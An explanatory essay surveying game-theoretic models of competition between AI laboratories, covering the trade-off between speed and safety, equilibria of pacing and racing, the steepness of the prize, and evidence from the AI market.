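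Grossman and Shapiro's result is a problem for a firm that wants to use its lead to work on safety. Waiting lets its rival catch up, and the race becomes most intense just as the lead runs out. The same problem arises with the punishment at the end of the last section, in which a firm that raced holds back until its rival catches up. Both firms would need a clear understanding of what happens once they are level.

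Experiments give this theory mixed support. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that people made the most effort when tied and the least when behind. But in another experiment, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders didn't invest more than followers who were only slightly behind.

### Racing to the Precipice

In all of these models, the losers lose only money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model to apply this kind of race to AI disaster.

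Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every level equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

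A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value of a rival's success to a team depends on "enmity", *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, enmity is 1, *μ* is 2 and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point, and winning is worth the safety level, *s*. It also adds a point of disaster risk in the one case in five where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s*/2 = 1/5, so every team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. With two teams, each would have won anyway half the time, so the balance is at *s*/2 = 1/2 and both choose complete safety.

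If teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead and enmity, *e*, is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it nearly a 20% chance of winning without a disaster, instead of no chance. To remove that temptation, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Teams that are exactly level therefore take no precautions.

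Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. A higher *μ* always does too, because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less. More teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. If *μ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

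Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk in their model is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the case. With two teams and both *μ* and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public. They defended the case of complete ignorance as a fair description of AI research at the time, since teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That defence is weaker now that firms can compare their released models on public tests.

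The finding also seems to contradict the theory of repeated competition, in which firms have to see a breach before they can punish it, but the teams in this model choose their safety level only once. They can use information to decide how much safety to give up, but not to reward a rival for holding back. The result is therefore a reason for caution about publishing the state of the race, and it has little bearing on whether firms that meet repeatedly should monitor each other. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs, and they favour mergers, shared discoveries and joint projects.

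The model is crude in other ways. Every team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety, and an enmity of 1 is extreme for a company whose owners would rather lose to a competitor than die. With enmity at 0.1 and *μ* at 1, ten or fewer teams would all choose complete safety if none of them knew any team's capability, including its own.

Later models keep the basic conflict between speed and safety but describe the industry in more detail. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, mentions a 2023 model by Jensen and colleagues that includes computing prices and safety subsidies, and a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. In Gan's model, as in Lee and Wilde's, extra competitors make each laboratory race harder, provided that they don't change the industry's total hazard at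 a given level of research. The largest change is that firms can now respond to each other during the race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that in a model with a single choice, a firm cannot see its rival stop and then stop too.

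## When a disaster would ruin every firm: a model with both racing and restraint

When firms can observe and respond to each other, a danger that threatens all of them can lead to either racing or restraint. It gives each firm a reason to slow down, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless may gain little by doing so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, works out when each consideration outweighs the other.

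The model has two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, and it never falls as that distance grows. Pausing doesn't remove the risk until the threshold catches up with the leading firm.

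Research costs nothing in the model. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*). If both firms race, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at the rate *α*, while its rival's progress makes that profit shrink at the rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow.

Firms in the model can show restraint out of self-interest alone, since disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

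In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 0.5 and the discount rate *r* is 3. The model has no natural unit of time. If one unit is ten years, each firm's profit grows by 10% a year when both race and 5% a year when both keep to the threshold, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

### Racing and pacing as complete plans

An equilibrium must specify what each firm would do from every position, including positions it may never reach. Fudenberg and Koh focus on two such plans. In the racing profile, both firms race from every position. In the pacing profile, they behave as follows.

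| Position | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Level, below the threshold | Both race up to it |
| Level, on the threshold | Both advance at speed *g* |
| Level, a little above the threshold | Both pause until it catches up |
| Level, far above the threshold | Both race forever |
| One firm behind | The follower races until it is level, and the leader either waits for it or keeps racing, whichever pays better |

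In the plan for restraint, the leader waits while the follower races. Catching up raises the follower's profit and adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the leader's capability. A slower follower would also make the leader wait longer, which would make waiting less attractive.

The leader faces a harder choice. If it keeps racing, it keeps its lead, but the hazard remains. If it waits, it loses its lead, but the two firms can then pace together safely.

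Both plans depend only on where the firms are now, not on what they did in the past. (Economists call an equilibrium of this kind Markov perfect.) Pacing still deters a firm from breaking away from a level position, because its rival would become a follower and race after it, keeping it from building up a lead.

Firms can be too far above the threshold for a pause to be worthwhile. Suppose the hazard above it is a constant 0.9, or 9% a year on the ten-year scale. In the example, evenly matched firms would then pause together if safety needed less than about 15 months to catch up. If it needed longer, they would race forever, because they would give up too much growth by pausing and would still be exposed to the danger during the pause.

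### Three ranges of danger

The hazard may rise as firms go further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. Which plans are equilibria depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which plans are equilibria |
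|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing |

The cutoffs come from comparing the danger with the growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow from speed 1 to speed 0.5, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 instead of 1, so joint pacing is worth it when the hazard it avoids is above 0.5. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses twice as much growth, because its own progress slows and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It therefore slows down alone only if the hazard is above 1.0.

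Firms that care only about profit therefore tolerate a lot of danger when racing is lucrative. On the ten-year scale, the lower cutoff is a disaster rate of 5% a year. The cutoff would be 20% a year in an industry where joint racing made profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than joint pacing.

Below the lower cutoff, each firm earns more from joint racing than from joint pacing. No equilibrium can keep level firms pacing forever, because either could do better by racing, whatever its rival did. The firms get the outcome they prefer, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, but everyone else bears the risk. The firms might still reach another arrangement that depends on past behaviour, and Fudenberg and Koh rule that out only if *r* plus the effective hazard is more than (*α*² + *β*²)/(*α* − *β*). In the example that threshold is 5, and the firms are too patient for the sum to exceed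 it.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9. For a firm that starts level on the threshold, permanent joint pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit, and permanent joint racing is worth about 0.34. Both firms prefer pacing, yet racing is also an equilibrium. This is the stag hunt described at the start, and it supports the argument of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that contrasts AI with a classic nuclear arms race. Level firms never face a prisoner's dilemma in this model, whatever the hazard, because rivals see a change of speed at once and can match it, so a firm never gets to race for long against a rival that is still holding back.

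Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead would rather pace for a while than race, even against a rival that never slows down, so racing from every position can't be an equilibrium. A firm can also use its rival's fear by pausing, which leaves the rival alone in front with good reason to slow down and so protects both of them. Fudenberg and Koh apply this reasoning repeatedly to derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date when *r* is greater than *α* and *g* is greater than 0.5.

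### Why slowing down alone can fail

In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts with 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, or two years on the ten-year scale. Until then, the leader's profit stays flat because the follower's progress cancels out its own. The value of the slowdown depends on what happens after the follower catches up.

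| Leader's choice | Follower's behaviour once level | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | Races | 0.3448 |
| Slow down, then race | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slow down, then pace | Paces | 0.370 |

If the leader slows down but its rival will never stop racing, the leader gains two safe years but loses its lead, and ends up slightly worse off than if it had kept racing. The same slowdown is the better choice if the rival will join in.

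A failed slowdown lowers the leader's value by about 1.5%, while a successful one raises it by about 7%. A leader that is unsure of its rival should therefore try slowing down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will join in. This threshold is much lower than the 60% in the second table of the opening section because here the leader can start racing again if its rival does not slow down.

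This low figure depends on the hazard being almost high enough to justify slowing down alone, and on the lead being small. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, a leader on the threshold will wait for a cooperative rival only if its lead is less than about 0.29, a gap that takes nearly six years to close. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.04, or ten months. The leader in the example has a lead of 0.10, so at that lower hazard it would race even if it knew its rival would cooperate.

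A firm might do better if it could commit to stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. A firm that has stopped can never catch up, so its rival can stop too without losing its position. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the time the rate of disaster matches the rate at which further progress would raise profit against a rival that stands still. So racing forever is no longer an equilibrium if the danger eventually reaches that level.

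Binding commitments also help in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Anthropic's six-week delay is closer to the temporary slowdown in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, since the company can resume at full speed afterwards.

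### What a threat to race adds

Fudenberg and Koh also consider plans that depend on past behaviour. One is the grim trigger described earlier, which sustains permanent pacing exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing at every point along the path.

The condition is necessary because a firm can always race, and the worst its rival can do in reply is to race as well, so no firm will accept less than it would earn from joint racing. The condition is sufficient because, without a head start, a firm that abandons joint pacing gets only what it would earn from joint racing.

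The threat must also be credible. A firm that holds back by one unit of capability lowers the logarithm of its profit by at least *α*. It reduces its accumulated hazard by at most the highest possible hazard divided by 1 − *g*. So racing is the best reply to a rival that races, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*.

In the example with a constant hazard, the threat to race works between 0.5 and 1.0. Above 1.0 it isn't credible, but the firms no longer need it, because a leader would rather wait than race. This partly answers the worry that firms that fear catastrophe can't credibly threaten to race, since in this model the threat stops being credible only when fear alone is enough to sustain pacing.

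Plans that depend on past behaviour can also increase the danger. If *r* plus a constant hazard is less than *α*, there are cases in the middle range where both firms earn more by cooperating above the safety threshold, taking turns to race, than by pacing. One firm races while the other waits, then they swap, and each earns so much during its long spells in front that it accepts the risk.

### Faster safety, higher risk, greater patience

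Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, higher risk and greater patience each favour pacing, or at least never favour racing. Their formulas show how this works in the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, where the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

| Change to the example | Effective hazard | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
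| None | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Both |
| Safety speed *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Pacing, but not racing |
| Hazard doubles at every distance | 1.44 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing |
| Discount rate *r* falls from 3 to 2 | 1.12 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing |

Faster safety progress has two opposing effects. It lowers the effective hazard of racing, because racers pull away from the threshold more slowly. But it also lowers the cutoffs, because firms that pace can grow faster and so give up less by pacing. The cutoffs fall by more than the hazard because Fudenberg and Koh assume that each further step above the threshold adds no more to the hazard than the step before. Their proof does not cover a hazard that accelerates with capability.

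Even very fast safety progress doesn't always rule out racing. Suppose the hazard is a constant times the distance above the threshold. With the example's other numbers, both equilibria exist for any constant between 2 and 4 when *g* is very close to 1. Racing is then barely faster or more dangerous than pacing.

Higher risk favours pacing for the obvious reason that it reduces what a firm can expect to earn from racing.

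In this model, patience matters because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in the race, not because they care more about future retaliation, as in the theory of oligopoly. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the danger doesn't grow, and patience has no effect on either cutoff.

### How well the assumptions fit the industry

The model has two firms, but at least four large American laboratories are competing. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument for stopping extends to any number of firms. The last firm still developing prefers to stop, the previous firm can foresee this, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves its results only for two firms, and having more could make pacing harder, because a single determined racer can push the frontier above the threshold. Firms other than the leader may also contribute to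 the danger. In Gan's model, all three laboratories add to it, and each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds.

Real firms also differ. The result about trigger strategies allows for this, but it requires each firm to prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and one firm's *α* is 3 instead of 2, because it profits more from its own progress. That firm's lower cutoff is 1.0, which is above the hazard, so it prefers joint racing and its rival can't deter it by threatening to race.

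Unlike frontier firms, both firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is and how the hazard rises above it. People who want a slowdown also disagree about how long safety work needs. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right and the frontier is already above the threshold, the model predicts that level firms wouldn't pause for long enough. With the example's numbers and the ten-year scale, no constant hazard would make them pause for more than about three and a half years. Firms would pause for longer if they were more patient or cared about more than profit.

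In the model, safety progress happens at a fixed rate that firms can't change, but real firms can pay for more of it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, this cuts the chance to 51% without delaying any capability.

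If firms could raise *g*, pacing would become easier, since the threshold would rise faster. But each firm would also be tempted to leave that work to the others. Amodei points out that other companies can adopt safety techniques once somebody publishes them, so a firm that pays for such research also helps its rivals.

An outside competitor could undo pacing altogether. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind, race at full speed and don't respond to what American firms do. If the American firms advance at half speed, the Chinese developers catch up in 18 months and then push the frontier above the threshold themselves. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that this calculation leaves out the main American advantage, about nine times as much computing power for AI. If having less computing power limited the Chinese developers to 60% of full speed, they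 would need seven and a half years to catch up. Lifland considers the American lead far too short for the slowdown he thinks necessary, and concludes that such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement.

The model also assumes that executives believe in the danger, as many people inside the firms evidently do. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. However, the model requires executives to believe that the risk is high enough, not only that it is real. On the ten-year scale, an executive who cared only about profit and put the risk at 1% a year would still prefer joint racing, because the lower cutoff is 5%.

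Executives may also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Cowen writes that each of them distrusts the others with very powerful AI and sincerely believes the world would be best off if his own company won. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard is the same whichever firm leads, so caring about the rest of humanity makes restraint easier. If Cowen is right, caring about humanity could instead make restraint harder, because a leader that waited for its follower to catch up would give up its lead to a company it considers dangerous.

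## How the shape of the prize changes the race

A firm that distrusts its rivals' AI wants to be first even if being first isn't profitable. Most firms also race for more ordinary reasons. The prize may be the profit from selling models, which a firm earns month by month and splits with competitors. It may be market leadership, which means being the usual supplier for years. Or it may be a strategic advantage, if AI that builds its own successors puts one firm permanently ahead.

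These prizes differ in size and in steepness, which is how much a small lead raises a firm's chance of winning the prize or its share of it. Suppose two evenly matched firms split a market worth $100 billion a year. In a flat contest, a one-month lead might raise the leader's share from 50% to 52%, an extra $2 billion a year. In a steep contest, the same lead might raise it to 90%, an extra $40 billion a year. The flat market would have to be twenty times as large to give a firm the same incentive to gain that lead.

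### How far firms go before they stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows how the steepness of the prize affects the race. In the model, two firms advance at the same fixed speed, and each can see when the other stops. A firm that stops can't restart, but it keeps earning from what it has built.

In one of the paper's examples, the prize grows at rate *β* as a firm's own technology improves. With steepness *γ*, each unit of lead multiplies the ratio of the leader's share to its rival's by e^*γ*. The rate of disaster starts at *λ*₀ and grows at rate *κ* as the leading firm advances.

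If the firms are level and one takes a small step while the other stays put, the profit of the firm that moves rises at the rate *β* + *γ*/2. The *β* comes from better technology and the *γ*/2 from customers it takes from its rival. The step also exposes all its future profit to the current rate of disaster. The firm therefore prefers to continue, even against a rival that is about to stop, until the rate of disaster reaches *β* + *γ*/2, at a technology level of (1/*κ*)·ln((*β* + *γ*/2)/*λ*₀).

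This level is a ceiling in every equilibrium, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop too. With *β* = 0.3, *κ* = 0.4 and *λ*₀ = 0.2, the formula gives these ceilings. The last column adds up the disaster rate along the way.

| Steepness *γ* | Share of a firm one unit ahead | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 3.5 | 78% |
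| 2 | 88% | 4.7 | 94% |

If the two firms could agree on a single stopping point, they would choose 1.0 in every row, because when both advance together, neither gains share and so neither gets the extra *γ*/2. Fudenberg and Koh describe the ceiling as the choice of a firm that keeps wrongly believing its rival is about to stop.

The firms may stop short of the ceiling. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. When *γ* is 1, the floor is about 1.9, and the chance of disaster before reaching it is 44%. In every equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times below it. Fudenberg and Koh compute one kind of equilibrium, in which a particular firm is expected to stop first. With these numbers, the firms stop together when the contest is moderately steep and separately once *γ* passes about 1.8. The floor also falls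 when the contest is very steep, because a firm far ahead already has nearly all the customers and gains little by continuing.

The size of the prize doesn't appear in the formula. In *Racing to Ruin*, the only downside of progress is the risk to the prize itself, so doubling the prize doubles both what a firm could gain from another step and what it could lose in a disaster. In the contests described earlier, by contrast, firms pay for effort with money, so a prize twice as large makes them spend twice as much.

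A bigger market can make firms stop sooner. In another example, better technology cuts production costs in an ordinary market where firms choose quantities. With a constant disaster rate of 0.5 and the paper's other numbers, raising the highest price any customer would pay from 5 to 7 lowers the ceiling from 0.59 to 0.25. At 9, the firms don't advance at all, because their margins are already so high that lower costs would add little to the profits they would be risking.

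### What a month of delay costs a racing laboratory

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes the steepness of the prize in a model of three AI laboratories. Gan follows them from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research. At a share of 50%, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Going slower gives safety research more time, so in this scenario each month of delay reduces the danger.

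If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three such businesses, which is half of the industry's total value. Gan models who wins as a logit contest, in which each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by a constant e^*κ*. (Here *κ* measures the steepness of the contest, not the growth of the hazard.) Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

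A month's delay lowers a laboratory's expected value by 0.25% through discounting and by another 2.5% through worse odds of winning. It reduces only the danger from the laboratory's own research, which is a third of the total. The laboratory will therefore accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. In general, the required cut is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate and *π* is the prize's share of industry value.

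| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Size, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality (ignoring the danger to the other laboratories) | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 7.50 |

If a common rule set one pace for all three firms in their joint interest, delay would hurt them only through discounting. Any month of delay that cut the hazard by at least 0.25 points would then be worthwhile. Making the contest flatter or steeper changes the outcome as follows.

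| Case | Effect of a one-year lead on the odds | Research share | Length, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | None | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Racing, no reward for speed | None | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Racing, *κ* halved | × 1.6 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Racing, baseline | × 2.5 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, *κ* doubled | × 6.0 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Doubling the steepness adds only six points of risk because the laboratories run out of computing power to put into research. Gan reserves 5% of their computing power for safety, so research can't exceed 95%.

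Part of this result follows from how Gan set *κ*. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would put 50% of their computing power into research and chose the value of *κ* that makes them do so, rather than estimating it from market data. At that speed, a month's delay would cut the hazard by 8.3 points. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 points of the reduction that a laboratory gives up by not waiting, so the contest has to account for the rest. Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle.

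The contest's share of the danger is also uncertain. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but if the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, those figures fall to 69% and 20%. The effect of halving *κ* seems more useful than these attributions because it shows how much risk a flatter prize could remove if laboratories do race this hard.

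The size of the prize also affects the risk in this model. Cutting the prize from half of industry value to a quarter lowers the risk to 49%, as halving *κ* does. In *Racing to Ruin*, doubling the prize doesn't change the proportion of a laboratory's value that depends on its speed. A larger prize raises that proportion in Gan's model because every laboratory keeps a business whoever wins.

The size of the prize also affects how rivals respond to restraint. When one laboratory slows slightly, the other two become more likely to win. They slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times a laboratory's business, because they already expect much of what they could gain, but they speed up if it is worth less. In the baseline, when one laboratory slows all the way to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

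### Publishing every finding at once

Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. All three would then work from the same frontier, so none could improve its odds by going faster. The hazard externality would disappear too. Extra research by one laboratory would bring everyone's arrival forward a third as much, and add a third as much danger, as the same extra research by all three. Each laboratory would therefore weigh speed against danger in the same proportion as the common rule does, and would slow to the pace set by that rule.

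Few economists would expect openness to slow a race, and this result holds only if the openness is complete. Gan points out that delaying publication restores a head start, that private research gives laboratories a reason to speed up again, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. No laboratory would want to be the only one publishing, either. Once the others have published, a laboratory that withholds a finding gains a lead without giving anything in return. Publication would therefore have to be a common rule that somebody enforces.

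The predicted pace, 0.06% of computing power, is also implausibly slow. Gan's laboratories earn nothing from customers along the way, whereas real ones sell each better model as soon as it is ready.

### Sharing the prize with the follower

Another way to narrow the gap between winning and losing is to give the loser part of the prize. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates how large that part would need to be. In Tan's model, two players, either countries or companies, decide whether to deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy pays the cost and takes most of the value, but both suffer the same disaster if the AI turns out to be unsafe.

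Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 200 in a disaster. If a safe AI is worth 40 and the winner takes everything, the leader's expected payoff is 32 from the AI, minus 40 for the risk of disaster and 10 for deployment, or −18. The follower's is −40. Each player would therefore rather lead than follow, even though both would get zero if nobody deployed. The risk of disaster doesn't affect the choice between leading and following because the expected loss of 40 is the same either way.

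With these numbers, leading beats following whenever the AI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is profitable only if the AI is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a disaster costs 400 instead of 200, the upper limit rises to 112.5 while the lower limit stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

A share for the follower shrinks the region.

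| Follower's share | Leading beats following above | Deployment is profitable above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 83 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 104 |
| 44% | 112.5 | 112.5 |

A modest consolation prize has little effect, because the follower needs about 44% of the total prize to close the region, and the required share approaches half as the disaster gets worse. Tan suggests windfall clauses, which are commitments to share extraordinary profits from AI. For a clause to work, firms would have to believe that the winner would still honour it.

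The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds off, the other will go ahead. In the example, a player confident that its rival would wait would compare −18 with zero and wait too, as in the stag hunt. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. Fudenberg and Koh instead let a rival see a stop and respond to it, which is why a higher hazard lowers the ceiling in their model but does not change what Tan's players do.

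Despite that disagreement, less steep prizes reduce racing in both models. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, get the same result for two states choosing between racing and a moratorium. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower level of perceived harm from losing control of AI.

Sharing profits can't satisfy a firm that mainly distrusts its rival. Suppose a company thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance. In Tan's example, deploying first lowers the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 20 to the company. Deployment costs 10, so the company would deploy first even if its AI earned nothing. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the feared disaster.

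### How winner-take-all the market has been

So far, early leads in AI have not lasted. In a survey by Menlo Ventures (2025), OpenAI's share of companies' use of language models fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, behind Anthropic at 32% and ahead of Google at 20%. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) notes that the survey covered 150 technical decision-makers and that Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic.

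Revenue has since moved the same way. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. EconoTimes put it at about $81 billion at the end of October (*Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI lost the lead, but its annualised revenue still tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion in August 2026, which would not have happened in a winner-take-all market.

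Many customers also buy from more than one supplier. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, found that 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. OpenAI still received about 56% of their spending on models. Menlo's ranking appears to differ, but it measured use rather than spending and included startups. The executives in a16z's survey expected OpenAI's share of spending to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Anthropic's total revenue overtook OpenAI's within months. Total revenue isn't the same measure as these companies' spending, but buyers evidently didn't foresee how far the market would move.

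The contracts make such shifts easy. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes part of the company's slower growth in the third quarter to rivals' models having become relatively better. (Slower growth still meant 45% in three months.)

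A market like this can be steep without being winner-take-all. If customers switch quickly, a firm with a slightly better model wins a lot of business this quarter and loses it when a competitor does better. The only estimate of how long leads last comes from an analyst note, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). It puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months, which would leave between a quarter and a half of the lead after a year. The note adds that switching costs last longer. For instance, Anthropic's coding tool has 54% of the corporate coding market and is built into customers' software systems in ways that are hard to undo.

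When leads are temporary, there are later rounds of competition, which tacit coordination needs, but the firms' finances make it harder to sit out a round. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power, and must pay for much of it even if its customers use very little. A firm with such large commitments can't simply accept a smaller market share for a year. Anthropic is also offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. If many accept, the firm that leads when they sign will keep them for longer.

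Cheap models with openly available weights, which anyone can download and run, limit how much a leader can charge. One technology executive quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) called the risk of business customers moving to cheaper models "existential". There is less evidence that customers have already moved. In Menlo's mid-2025 figures, Meta's open models had 9% of corporate use and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1%. Anthropic's prospectus lists being forced to cut prices as a risk, but the company was still earning more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure.

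Open models affect racing in two opposite ways. They reduce the profit from being ahead, which should weaken the incentive to race, but they also reduce what a firm can earn if it pauses. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has built. But if a free model matches last year's frontier, a firm that pauses for a year can no longer charge much for its technology.

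### Whether automated research would make a small lead decisive

All of this evidence comes from a market in which people still direct AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for AI developing its own successors without human help. The argument for a decisive lead is that the first firm to reach this stage would have the best AI systems for doing research, and those systems would build still better ones.

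Gan's scenario shows how a constant lead in time could become a growing lead in capability. A laboratory working at full speed covers only about 4% of the distance in the first three months, reaches the halfway point after 15 months, and covers the second half in the last three. A laboratory that is three months ahead therefore has almost no advantage at first, but when it finishes, its rival is only halfway.

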